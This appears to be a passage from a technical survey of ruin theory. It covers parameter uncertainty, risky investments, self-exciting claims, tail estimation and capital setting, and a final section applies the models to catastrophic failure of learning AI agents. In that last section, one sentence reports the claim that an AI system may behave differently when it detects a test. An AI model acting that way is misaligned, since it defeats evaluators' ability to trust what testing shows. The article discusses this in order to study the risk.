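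An insurer can discover and correct a mistaken assumption, which it can't do with bad luck. The averaging method above goes back to Bühlmann, who used it in 1972 to study premiums that adjust to claims experience. Dutang and colleagues also consider an insurer with little room to raise premiums that stops trading once it realizes its business is unprofitable.

However, an insurer can lose a lot of money before it detects a small error. If the true mean claim is 1.3 and the premium rate is 1.2, it typically takes about 680 claims for the average claim to be two standard errors above the premium rate. By then the insurer has lost about 68 on average.

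### Uncertainty within safe limits

The ruin probability still decays exponentially with capital if every possible parameter value leaves a clear profit. Albrecher and colleagues show that if $\Theta$ is always at least some $\theta_1 > \theta_0$, the ruin probability is at most that of an insurer whose claims have rate $\theta_1$. For example, if the mean claim is known to be at most 1.1, the adjustment coefficient is at least 0.076, and the ruin probability at a capital of 50 is at most 2.1%.

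*Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (Sakuma and Tashiro, 2026) gives sharper results when the claim rate is unknown. If the highest possible claim rate has positive probability, the ruin probability falls exponentially, as it would at that claim rate, but scaled by the probability of that rate. If the possible claim rates approach the maximum continuously, the ruin probability also has a factor that falls like a power of $u$, because only claim rates within about $1/u$ of the maximum matter.

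Suppose the exponential insurer's claim rate is either 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability. At a capital of 50, its ruin probability is 0.71%, about 35 times the probability at a known rate of 1. The higher rate accounts for more than 99.9% of this probability. Ruin still comes from a long run of bad claims, but when it occurs, the insurer has almost always underestimated its claim rate.

The same uncertainty matters much less to the Pareto insurer. Sakuma and Tashiro prove that, for subexponential record losses and rates that stay below the break-even point,

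$$\psi(u) \sim \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\Lambda\mu}{c-\Lambda\mu}\right]\bar F_I(u),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the random claim rate. Here the expectation is 7 instead of 5, so for large capital the uncertainty makes ruin only 40% more likely.

### Reserves in a risky asset

Now suppose the exponential insurer knows its claim distribution but keeps all its reserves in an asset such as a share index. The asset's price follows a geometric Brownian motion with mean return $a$ and volatility $\sigma$, which means that its logarithm is a Brownian motion with drift $a - \sigma^2/2$. Define

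$$\beta = \frac{2a}{\sigma^2} - 1 .$$

*In the insurance business risky investments are dangerous* (Frolova, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov, 2002) proves that the ruin probability falls like $u^{-\beta}$ if $\beta > 0$ and that ruin is certain if $\beta < 0$. Later work showed that ruin is also certain if $\beta = 0$.

With a mean return of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, $\beta$ is 1.5, so the ruin probability falls with the same power of capital as it does for the Pareto insurer. Ruin becomes certain once volatility reaches about 32%. At a volatility of 40%, the expected value of an investment still grows by 5% a year, but a typical investment shrinks by about 3% a year. The surplus then keeps returning to moderate levels, and each return carries some risk of ruin.

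Higher premiums do not change either conclusion. In *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments*, Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny (2010) prove upper and lower bounds proportional to $u^{-\beta}$ for any premium rate that stays below a fixed limit. The rate can vary randomly or be too low to cover expected claims, and claims need only have a finite moment of order slightly above $\beta$. With the 20% asset, the exponent is therefore 1.5 for both insurers.

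The theorems are more informative about the exponent than about the level of risk. If the exponential insurer receives one claim a year on average, Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny's upper estimate of the ruin probability is about $4{,}500\,u^{-1.5}$, which exceeds 100% when capital is below about 270. The estimate ignores premium income, so it is probably far too high.

We can calculate the risk exactly for a simpler case, a fund that pays out 1 a year and receives no income except from its investments. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2015), in *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*, use this case to bound the ruin probability of an insurer that pays annuities. By a theorem of Dufresne, the fund runs out with probability

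$$P\!\left(\Gamma_\beta < \frac{2}{\sigma^2u}\right),$$

where $\Gamma_\beta$ has a gamma distribution with shape $\beta$ and rate 1. At a guaranteed return of 5%, a fund of 20 would last forever. With a volatility of 20%, the result is very different:

| Starting fund | Probability that it runs out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.82% |

The payments here are not random at all, so the power law comes entirely from the investments.

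### The random recursion

To see where the exponent comes from, look at the surplus just after each claim and ignore premiums. Between claims, the surplus is multiplied by a random growth factor, and then the claim is subtracted. Let $M_n$ be the inverse of the $n$-th growth factor, so that it converts an amount at the $n$-th claim into its value at the previous one. The total value of all claims, discounted to the start, is

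$$H = M_1X_1 + M_1M_2X_2 + M_1M_2M_3X_3 + \dots,$$

and the insurer is ruined if $H > u$. With premiums included, $P(H>u)$ is an upper bound on the ruin probability.

After the first claim the situation repeats itself, so $H = M_1(X_1 + H')$, where $H'$ has the same distribution as $H$ and is independent of $M_1$ and $X_1$. Suppose that $P(H>x)$ behaves like $Kx^{-\beta}$. For large $x$, adding one claim makes little difference, but multiplying by $M_1$ does:

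$$P(M_1H' > x) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[K(x/M_1)^{-\beta}\big] = Kx^{-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_1^\beta\big].$$

This agrees with the assumed tail only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_1^\beta\big] = 1 .$$

Kesten proved in 1973 that recursions of this kind have power-law tails, and Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny use Goldie's later version of the result. Researchers also use the recursion to model noise in neural network training.

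For geometric Brownian motion, the mean of $M^h$ over a period of length $t$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-h\Big(a-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big)t + \frac{h^2\sigma^2t}{2}\right),$$

which equals 1 at $h = 2a/\sigma^2-1$ whatever the length of the period. The condition on $M_1$ is Lundberg's equation in logarithms, since it says that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta\ln M_1}] = 1$. The logarithm of the discount factor replaces the net loss per cycle, $\beta$ replaces the adjustment coefficient, and $\ln u$ replaces the starting capital. The exponential bound then becomes $e^{-\beta\ln u} = u^{-\beta}$.

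Ruin therefore comes from a long bad stretch, this time in investment returns. In their proof of a lower bound, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov consider a path on which the reserve shrinks by at least a fixed proportion over each of $n$ successive intervals, with $n$ roughly proportional to $\ln u$, until one more bad interval exhausts it. The probability of $n$ such intervals is $p^n$ for some $p<1$, which is roughly a power of $u$.

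Exponential tilting shows that on a typical path to ruin from a large capital, the asset's average logarithmic growth rate changes sign. For the 20% asset, it is about −3% a year instead of 3%. On such paths, ten times as much capital delays ruin by only about 77 years.

### Investing a share or a fixed amount

Investing only part of the reserve raises the exponent $\beta$. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov show that if a fixed share $s$ is in the risky asset and the rest earns nothing, $a$ becomes $as$ and $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma s$, so ruin is certain unless $s < 2a/\sigma^2$. For an asset with a mean return of 5% and a volatility of 40%, the share must be below 62.5%. With a quarter of the reserve in the asset with 20% volatility, $\beta$ rises from 1.5 to 9. The ruin probability then decays much faster, but it still follows a power law for any positive share.

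If the insurer holds a fixed amount in the asset, its ruin probability still falls exponentially with initial capital. Suppose the exponential insurer, with one claim a year on average, always keeps 5 in the 20% asset, borrowing if its surplus is lower. Its investment gains and losses no longer grow with its capital, and they add a Brownian motion to the surplus with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1 per year. Lundberg's argument still works, and $R$ rises from 0.167 to 0.246, so the investment makes this insurer safer. The power law comes from investment losses that grow in proportion to capital.

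Ma and Sun (2003), in *Ruin Probabilities for Insurance Models Involving Investments*, derive exponential and power-law bounds from one family of martingales. A bound of the form $e^{-I(u)}$ is exponential if $I$ is linear and a power law if $I$ is logarithmic. He and Borovkov (2023), in *On ruin probabilities in a Sparre Andersen type model*, also obtain power-law bounds in a more complicated model, where the investment's return and volatility switch to new random values after every claim.

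### Claims that trigger more claims

One claim can make others more likely, as when a cyberattack spreads between companies. In a Hawkes process, the claim rate jumps by $\eta$ after each claim and decays back toward a base rate $b$ at rate $\delta$. Each claim directly triggers $q = \eta/\delta$ further claims on average, which can trigger others. If $q<1$, a cluster contains $1/(1-q)$ claims on average, and the long-run claim rate is $b/(1-q)$.

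For light-tailed claims, self-excitation changes only the rate at which the ruin probability decays exponentially, as long as the insurer makes a profit on average. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) cites Stabile and Torrisi's proof of this and adds that ruin is certain if $q\ge1$ or if premiums don't exceed the long-run rate of claims.

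We can find the new rate by treating each cluster as a single claim. Its moment generating function $g(h)$ equals that of its first claim multiplied by the contribution of a Poisson number of smaller clusters, and Lundberg's equation uses the rate at which clusters begin:

$$g(h) = m(h)\,e^{q(g(h)-1)}, \qquad b\,(g(R)-1) = cR .$$

Suppose the exponential insurer has $q = 0.5$, and we halve its base rate to keep the long-run claim rate at 1. Its adjustment coefficient falls from 0.167 to 0.064, so it needs about 2.6 times as much capital to meet a very low target ruin probability. With $q = 0.9$, the coefficient is 0.0028, and the insurer needs almost 60 times as much.

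Ruin comes from a period with more and larger clusters than usual, but near $q=1$ a single cluster can cause much of the loss. At $q=1$, the number of claims in a cluster has a power-law tail and an infinite mean. At $q=0.9$, the tail follows almost the same power law up to roughly 190 claims and falls exponentially beyond that. At moderate capital, an insurer with $q$ near 1 can therefore resemble one with heavy-tailed claims.

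### A random clock

In the model of random business time described earlier, many claims arrive at once whenever the clock jumps ahead. Klinge and Schmeck prove that the combined losses are heavy-tailed if and only if the clock's jumps or the individual claims are heavy-tailed.

A light-tailed clock lowers the adjustment coefficient but keeps the decay exponential, provided the coefficient still exists. In one of their examples, claims are exponential, and on average 20% of the clock's advance is steady and 80% comes from exponential jumps of mean 10. At a premium rate of 1.2, this clock lowers the adjustment coefficient from 0.167 to 0.018. Ruin still comes from a long bad stretch, although a few large clock jumps may account for much of the loss.

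For subexponential claims, a light-tailed clock has no effect in the limit. Klinge and Schmeck show that clustering lowers the frequency of combined losses and raises the tail of each one by the same factor. The Pareto insurer's ruin probability at very large capital therefore stays the same.

With a heavy-tailed clock, the power law mentioned earlier replaces exponential decay. If the clock jumps by a large amount $s$, about $\lambda s$ claims arrive together, and by the law of large numbers they add up to about $\lambda\mu s$. The combined loss is therefore as heavy-tailed as the jump, even though the individual claims are light-tailed.

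In another of their examples, 90% of time passes steadily and the rest in Pareto jumps. With exponential claims, a tail index of 2.5 for the jumps and a premium rate of 1.2, their formula gives

$$\psi(u) \approx 0.0029\,u^{-1.5} .$$

At a capital of 50, this is about 8 in a million, compared with the exponential insurer's ruin probability of 2 in 10,000, so ordinary accumulated losses are still the main danger. The power law becomes the larger of the two at a capital of about 70. At 200, it gives a ruin probability of about one in a million, compared with about 3 in $10^{15}$ without the clock.

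At such levels of capital, ruin comes from one event, such as a hailstorm that damages thousands of cars. An insurer that examined only individual claim sizes would miss this danger, because those sizes would look exponentially distributed even during the ruinous storm.

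## Estimating from data which regime applies

Even if claims are independent and their distribution never changes, an insurer has to infer that distribution from past claims. The far end of the tail matters most for ruin but has the fewest observations.

### Estimating the adjustment coefficient

For a single cycle with net loss $Z$, Lundberg's equation is $\mathbb{E}[e^{RZ}] = 1$. The usual estimate replaces this expectation with an average over $n$ observed cycles:

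$$\hat R = \sup\Big\{h \ge 0 : \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{hZ_i} \le 1\Big\}.$$

*Empirical bounds for ruin probabilities* (Grandell, 1979) derives estimates of $R$ from claims data, along with confidence intervals for the ruin probability. *Confidence bounds for the adjustment coefficient* (Pitts, Grübel and Embrechts, 1996) compares several ways of finding the margin of error, including the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random samples from the original data.

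If the insurer knows that its claims are exponential, it can instead insert the observed mean claim and claim rate into the formula $R = 1/\mu - \lambda/c$. *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) works out this case. With 1,000 claims, the standard error of this estimate is 0.041, compared with 0.042 for the general estimate, so knowing the type of distribution barely reduces the error.

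Either way, the standard error of the estimate of $R$ is about a quarter of the true value, 0.167. A typical 95% confidence interval for $R$ runs from 0.09 to 0.25. With capital of 50, these limits correspond to ruin probabilities of 1.2% and 3 in a million. The insurer would need about 23,000 claims to estimate $R$ to within 10%.

The usual margins of error also require $m(2R)$ to be finite, because the variance of $e^{hX}$ is $m(2h) - m(h)^2$. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) shows that averages of exponentials can converge even where normal error bars are wrong. For exponential claims, $m(2R)$ is infinite if the safety loading is above 100%.

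### Heavy-tailed claims and a finite estimate

The average of $e^{hX}$ over any finite sample of claims is finite for every $h$. So if the insurer made a profit over the sample and had a net loss in at least one cycle, $\hat R$ is positive and finite, even when the true distribution has no exponential moment. Rohwer and colleagues explain that for large $h$ the largest observation dominates the average. If claims have no upper limit, the estimate then reflects the size of that one observation rather than the true tail.

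About one in 1,000 of the Pareto insurer's claims exceeds 22. If the largest of 1,000 claims is 22 and the sample otherwise follows the true distribution, $\hat R$ is about 0.08. At a capital of 100, the estimated ruin probability is then about 0.03%, while the true value is 1.5%.

The estimate improves only slowly with more data. The largest of a million claims is typically a few hundred. If it is 375, $\hat R$ is about 0.02, and the estimated ruin probability at a capital of 1,000 is a few in a billion, but the true value is 0.03%.

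Duffy and Williamson (2015), in *Estimating large deviation rate functions*, prove that the estimated moment generating function converges to the true one even for heavy-tailed losses. For the Pareto insurer, $\hat R$ therefore tends to zero, but at any given time it looks like an ordinary adjustment coefficient. Engineers face the same problem when they use this kind of estimate to predict queues in communication networks. Duffy and Meyn (2009), in *Estimating Loynes' exponent*, assume a condition under which long queues build up from many increments rather than from a single very large one. An insurer has to check the tail before relying on such an assumption.

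### The mean-excess plot

The plot shows the mean excess over a level $v$, $e(v) = \mathbb{E}[X - v \mid X > v]$, which we used earlier to measure the deficit at ruin. We estimate it by adding up the observed excesses over $v$ and dividing by the number of claims above $v$. The estimate is roughly flat in $v$ for exponential claims and follows a rising straight line for Pareto claims. For the exponential insurer, $e(v) = 1$ at every level, and for the Pareto insurer, $e(v) = 1 + v/1.5$.

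The plot is least reliable at high levels. Among 1,000 of the Pareto insurer's claims, only about six exceed 10. The true mean excess over 10 is 7.7, but an average of six excesses has a standard error of about 7. The method also assumes a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, the plot still shows finite values, but they don't estimate anything.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator measures the tail index $\alpha$ from the $k$ largest claims. With claims in decreasing order, $X_{(1)} \ge X_{(2)} \ge \dots$, it is

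$$\hat\alpha = \left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the tail is exactly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ above some level, then for claims above that level, the logarithm of the ratio of claim to level has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The Hill estimator of $\alpha$ is the reciprocal of the average of these logarithms. Its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of claims above the level, so 100 such claims give a two-standard-error margin of roughly 20% either way.

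The estimator assumes a regularly varying tail, and it returns a finite index whether or not the tail has one. This table shows what it would give with unlimited data:

| Claims used | Hill estimate, exponential insurer | Hill estimate, Pareto insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Above 5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Above 10 | 10.9 | 2.3 |

The Pareto insurer's true tail index is 2.5, and the exponential insurer has none. If we use all claims above 1, both appear to have very heavy tails. The difference becomes clear only at higher thresholds, where there are few claims to average.

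Analysts usually plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a range where it is stable. Resnick (1997), in *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, warns that the plot is often so volatile that finding this range is "more guesswork than science". He describes a way to smooth the plot, and recommends de Haan's moment estimator instead when the tail may be close to exponential.

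### The generalized Pareto fit

A third method fits a curve to the claims above a high threshold $v$. By a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, for a wide class of distributions the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - v > x \mid X > v) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold. The shape $\xi$ is $1/\alpha$ for a tail with index $\alpha$, zero for an exponential tail (where the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$), and negative for some tails with an upper limit. For the Pareto insurer, $\xi = 0.4$ and the formula is exact at every threshold. If $N$ claims exceed the threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a positive $\xi$ has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt N$.

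The theorem doesn't give a specific threshold. Setting it too low biases the estimates because the approximation is poor, and setting it too high leaves too few claims to fit.

A shape parameter $\xi$ between 0 and 1 means a power-law tail with a finite mean, so at large enough capital ruin comes from a single large claim. If $\xi = 0$, even a perfect estimate of the shape does not determine the regime, because exponential and lognormal claims both have $\xi = 0$ but only the lognormal is subexponential.

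### Danish fire losses

*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies these methods to large Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990. The data include 2,156 losses above 1 million kroner, adjusted for inflation to 1985 values, and the largest is 263 million. Each loss covers damage to buildings and contents as well as lost profits.

The mean-excess plot rises and is fairly straight, especially above 10 million, which suggests a power-law tail. McNeil then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution at several thresholds. The last two columns give the sizes that one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of these losses should exceed:

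| Threshold (million kroner) | Losses above it | Shape (standard error) | 1 in 1,000 (million) | 1 in 10,000 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 103 | 477 |

The shape parameter is clearly positive, so the data strongly favor a power law over an exponential tail. The parameter's value is much less certain. At a threshold of 10 million, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.77, which corresponds to a tail index from 4.4 down to 1.3. At 20 million, the interval extends above 1, where the mean loss would be infinite and ruin certain.

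The estimates also depend heavily on the largest loss. When McNeil removed it and kept the threshold at 10 million, the shape fell from 0.50 to 0.39 and the 1-in-1,000 loss from 95 to 77 million. When he instead added a hypothetical loss of 350 million, they rose to 0.60 and 118 million. He therefore warns against discarding the largest losses as outliers.

Estimates from curves fitted to all 2,156 losses vary even more. The lognormal puts the 1-in-10,000 loss at 239 million, less than the largest loss in the data, and the ordinary Pareto puts it at 1,453 million.

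Resnick reanalyzed the data with the Hill estimator and other methods, settled on a tail index of about 1.4, or a shape of 0.71, and considered a shape of 0.50 unlikely. For an insurer with these losses and very large capital, doubling the capital would halve the ruin probability if the shape were 0.50, but reduce it by only about a quarter if the shape were 0.71.

All these fits assume independent losses. Resnick found little evidence against this, although one of his tests, which compares the ranks of earlier and later losses, rejected independence at the 5% level.

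### Tails beyond the data

Glynn discusses the common complaint that the theory of heavy-tailed models requires claims to be subexponential "all the way to infinity". No finite data set can confirm this. Real claims may also have an upper limit, since the amount of property that can be destroyed is finite.

His reply is a theorem he proved with Olvera-Cravioto in 2007. It applies when claims have a regularly varying tail and we know their mean and their tail up to some level $y$. Any other regularly varying distribution with the same mean and the same tail up to $y$ gives a ruin probability that agrees with the true one in the limit, provided that $y$ becomes much larger than the starting capital $u$.

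This works because claims many times larger than the capital are too rare to cause much of the ruin. With a capital of 50, claims above 100 cause about 28% of the Pareto insurer's ruins, and claims above 500 cause only about 3%.

The theorem makes the requirement finite, but it is still very hard to meet. Only one in 6,900 of the Pareto insurer's claims exceeds 50. To estimate this frequency with a standard error of 20% of its value, the insurer would need about 25 such claims, which means a record of roughly 170,000 claims. Claims above 500 occur about once in two million, so the same precision would require a record of about 50 million.

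Suppose a second insurer has the same premium rate and the same claims, except that it pays at most 50 on each. Over 1,000 claims, there is an 87% chance that none exceeds 50, in which case the two insurers have identical records. With capital of 500, the Pareto insurer's ruin probability is 0.09%, while Lundberg's inequality puts the second insurer's below $10^{-12}$. If no claim has exceeded 50, the data can't show which of these figures is right.

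An insurer with this much capital has to extrapolate. McNeil prefers the generalized Pareto distribution for this because it has a theoretical justification, whereas another curve that happened to fit better would be an arbitrary choice. He also suggests adding hypothetical losses to the data to see how much the conclusions change.

### Setting capital from data

Suppose an insurer is confident that its losses are light-tailed but has only an estimate $\hat R$ of $R$. In *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*, Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026) prove that holding capital of $\ln(1/\delta)/\hat R$ is not enough to keep the ruin probability below $\delta$ when this target is very strict relative to the amount of data.

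The target is $\delta = e^{-sn}$, where $n$ is the number of observed cycles and $s$ is a fixed rate. The total probability of ruin accounts for randomness in both the sample, which determines the capital, and the future losses. Under the simple rule, this probability falls at a rate strictly below $s$ as $n$ grows.

Ruin can result from a combination of a misleading sample and bad luck later. Let $P$ be the true distribution, with adjustment coefficient $R$. The probability that the sample looks like some other distribution $Q$ is roughly $e^{-nD(Q\|P)}$, where the relative entropy $D(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The insurer then holds $sn/R_Q$, where $R_Q$ is the adjustment coefficient of $Q$, and its later ruin probability is roughly $e^{-snR/R_Q}$. The most likely combination determines the overall rate:

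$$\inf_Q\left\{D(Q\|P) + s\,\frac{R}{R_Q}\right\}.$$

If $Q = P$, the expression equals $s$. Moving $Q$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from $P$, in a direction that makes the adjustment coefficient look larger, lowers the second term in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but raises the first only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so the sum drops below $s$.

The main result of Henkes and colleagues is a formula for the capital needed. For each distribution $P$ that the insurer considers possible, let $I_P$ be the rate at which the probability of data like those observed falls with $n$. The required capital is

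$$n\,\sup_P \frac{(s - I_P)_+}{R_P},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A distribution with a small adjustment coefficient calls for a lot of capital, unless the data are very improbable under it. Subject to continuity conditions, any rule that never gives less than this formula achieves the rate $s$, and a rule that gives less for some data can fail to do so.

The theorem assumes that losses are independent and identically distributed, that an adjustment coefficient exists, and that future losses are independent of the sample. If $\delta$ stays fixed as the sample grows, the simple rule works in the limit.

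One of their worked examples, the difference of two exponential variables, covers the exponential insurer. Suppose that it has observed 1,000 claims and waiting times, and that their averages happen to equal the true means:

| Target ruin probability | Capital if $R$ is known | Capital from the 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 59 |
| 0.03% | 49 | 85 |
| 0.02% | 51 | Infinite |

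At 0.02%, the data aren't enough to rule out that the insurer only breaks even, so no finite amount of capital meets the target. These figures are approximate because the theorem concerns the limit of large $n$.

The guarantee also averages over all the samples the insurer might have seen. If observed claims exceed premiums, the formula can set required capital at zero, because such a sample is very improbable for any profitable insurer. Henkes and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean an insurer with such data is safe, so the rule would be a poor guide for a real insurer in that position.

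In an experiment with samples of 50 normally distributed net losses, the simple rule fell short of the target rate. The formula for normal losses came close to it, and a more general version that assumes no particular type of distribution exceeded it.

The general version still needs an assumption about the tail. If the insurer knows only that its adjustment coefficient is at least $a$, the formula soon settles at $sn/a$, however favorable the data are, because no sample can rule out a tiny chance of an enormous loss. To make use of the data, Henkes and colleagues also assume a known upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[e^{bZ}]$ for some $b > a$. An insurer can't get this bound from its claims record alone, but a contractual cap on each claim would provide one.

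## What each regime implies for a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes the results and uses them to choose better later. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action. An absorbing failure state is a failure state the agent can never leave. Ruin is such a state for an insurer, so ruin theory may help explain how a learning agent could fail catastrophically.

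### From insurer to agent

Several papers apply parts of the insurance model to AI agents. *Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) gives an agent a fixed reserve and charges each consequential action against it. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) studies an agent whose actions move it towards or away from catastrophe. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the way banks estimate credit losses to the harm done by agents. It favors modeling the number of harmful events as random, typically Poisson, and their sizes as heavy-tailed.

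A full correspondence with the Cramér–Lundberg model combines these ideas with some additions:

| Insurer | Learning agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | The further harm that people can tolerate before failure | Hao-Hsuan Chen's remaining reserve and Yujiao Chen's distance from catastrophe |
| Premiums | Repair and recovery, which restore this margin | Some actions increase the distance in Yujiao Chen's model; reading this as repair is an addition |
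| Claim | The harm done by one action | Hao-Hsuan Chen |
| Ruin | The absorbing failure state | Yujiao Chen |
| Safety loading | The fraction by which replenishment exceeds expected harm | Addition |

The biggest difference is that an insurer doesn't choose its claims, whereas an agent's policy partly determines the harm it does.

### Two arguments

The argument for the light-tailed case has three premises:

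1. The agent fails only if the harm it has done, less any repair, exceeds its initial margin $u$.
2. On average, the margin refills faster than harm uses it up.
3. The harms are independent, follow one fixed distribution and have an adjustment coefficient $R$.

Lundberg's inequality then bounds the probability of failure by $e^{-Ru}$, which falls exponentially as the margin $u$ grows. Failure follows a long run of bad losses, so anyone who tracks total losses has a chance to step in.

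The argument for the heavy-tailed case keeps the first two premises but replaces the third:

3. The harms are independent and follow one fixed distribution, and both this distribution and its integrated tail are subexponential.

When losses are heavy-tailed and the margin is large, failure usually comes from a single action, and the record looks normal until then. At moderate margins, other losses often precede that action. Extra margin and faster repair help only a little, so it is more effective to change the tail of the loss distribution, for instance by capping the harm that one action can do.

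Suppose an agent's harms follow the same process as the Pareto insurer's claims, and the agent has a margin of 50 that refills at a rate of 1.2. Its chance of ever failing is 5.7%, the same as the insurer's. If no action could do more than 5 units of harm, and the margin still refilled at the same rate, Lundberg's inequality would put this chance below 1 in 100,000.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents' losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control rare, severe harms. Insurers would then need much more capital, and with heavy enough tails, spreading risk over many policies would stop working. Risk spreading fails in this way only if losses have an infinite mean or something close to it.

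### When the agent's choices determine its losses

The assumption that harms are independent is hard to defend for an agent, because its actions all come from the same policy. A flaw that causes one harmful action can cause many more, and copies of the agent share the flaw. Suppose ten copies always make the same mistake together, but make mistakes a tenth as often, so expected harm is unchanged. With exponentially distributed harms and a margin of 50, the probability of failure rises from 0.02% to 36%.

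*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem for insurers. If many firms rely on one AI model and it fails, they all have losses at once.

Attacks create another kind of dependence. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker can make a harmful action more likely, widen its reach and hinder recovery at once. In their simulation, attacks happen in 3% of episodes but account for 98% of the worst 1%. The parameters are illustrative, so this result shows only how strong the effect could be.

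A single fault can also cause many small losses that together are fatal. The discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay by Wentworth, includes the example of Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US equities. In 2012, someone accidentally connected the real market to a program that generated random test orders. Fixing the problem took about 45 minutes, and by then the losses had ruined the company, although no single order needed to be very large.

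The best reply is that Lundberg's proof doesn't actually need independence. Let $Z$ be the net harm of the next step, meaning harm minus replenishment. It is enough that, whatever has happened so far,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{RZ}\mid \text{history}\big] \le 1 .$$

The bound $e^{-Ru}$ then follows much as before, however the agent chooses its actions, as long as every available action satisfies this condition.

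This requirement fails for the ten copies if we count their mistakes one by one, because the first mistake makes the next nine certain. We would have to treat all ten mistakes as one large harm, which gives a smaller $R$. For subexponential harms without a cap, no positive $R$ satisfies the condition.

### Decision processes with catastrophic states

An agent can also make itself safer by taking more care as its margin shrinks. Yujiao Chen shows when this happens in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state is a whole number, and catastrophe occurs when it reaches zero or below. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action with a fixed effect and a risky one that can raise or lower the state. The agent is not averse to risk as such, but maximizes the expected sum of these changes minus a penalty for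 catastrophe, with later amounts discounted.

In one example, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy is to take the safe action in the 30 states nearest catastrophe and the risky action everywhere else. Since no loss exceeds 30, an agent that follows this policy never reaches catastrophe.

The pattern reverses when both actions lose on average. In another example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one subtracts 18 on average but has a 40% chance of a gain of 30. The best policy takes the risky action in the 16 states nearest catastrophe, because failure is certain in the long run and only a lucky gain can postpone it. Yujiao Chen tested 69 declining cases, and in all of them the risky action was best in the states nearest catastrophe. Violating the second premise can therefore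 also make an agent take more risk as its margin runs out.

The main theorem concerns the growing case, far from catastrophe. It describes how much more the agent would lose in value from a step down than it would gain from a step up. To prove it, Yujiao Chen shows that the total value that the agent loses because catastrophe is possible falls exponentially with distance. The rate $R$ solves

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{RZ}\big] = 1,$$

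where $Z$ is the net loss from one risky step and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step relative to the current one. This is Lundberg's equation with discounting. In the first example, where $\beta = 0.95$, being 30 units further from catastrophe reduces the lost value by about 47%.

These results assume jumps of two fixed sizes, which are light-tailed. When Yujiao Chen added heavy-tailed noise to the outcomes, the measured loss sensitivity stayed within about 9% of the formula's value. But the simulation used a finite range of states, so this is weak evidence about unbounded losses. If a single action could do any amount of harm, no distance from catastrophe would be completely safe.

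A program that wasn't told the rules learned nearly the same values by trial and error. But it had 500,000 simulated episodes, each ending if it reached catastrophe, so it could learn caution by failing repeatedly. An agent whose failure is irreversible can't learn this way outside a simulation.

### When the agent keeps learning

Both arguments assume a fixed distribution of harms, but learning changes the policy and therefore the distribution. The agent's record then comes from policies it no longer follows. A record of 1,000 actions without serious harm is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 330. After a major update, the count has to start again. New abilities may also allow larger harms than any in the record. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers adapt to defenses and that a system may behave differently if it detects a test.

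If every version of the policy satisfies the condition on $\mathbb{E}[e^{RZ}\mid\text{history}]$ with the same $R$, the bound holds however often the policy changes. Learning should also help, because the agent or its developers can correct each failure they observe.

### Wentworth's fire insurer

Wentworth argues that correcting failures as they appear can't remove long-tail risk. The example is a fire insurance company that earns $2.5 million a month. About once every $N^{1.5}$ months it faces claims of around $N$ million dollars, which means $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Eventually it eliminates 95% of fires, but the largest ones have different causes and remain as likely as before. Wentworth concludes that expected profit was minus infinity at the start and still is. The company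 may be worse off, because it has eliminated the medium-sized fires that served as warnings.

The numbers don't quite support this conclusion. If claims exceed $N$ million dollars once every $N^{1.5}$ months, their average is finite, at about $3 million a month or less. An infinite average needs a heavier tail, such as one that falls like $N^{-0.5}$. Wentworth seems to have used 1.5 as the exponent of the density of claim sizes rather than of the tail.

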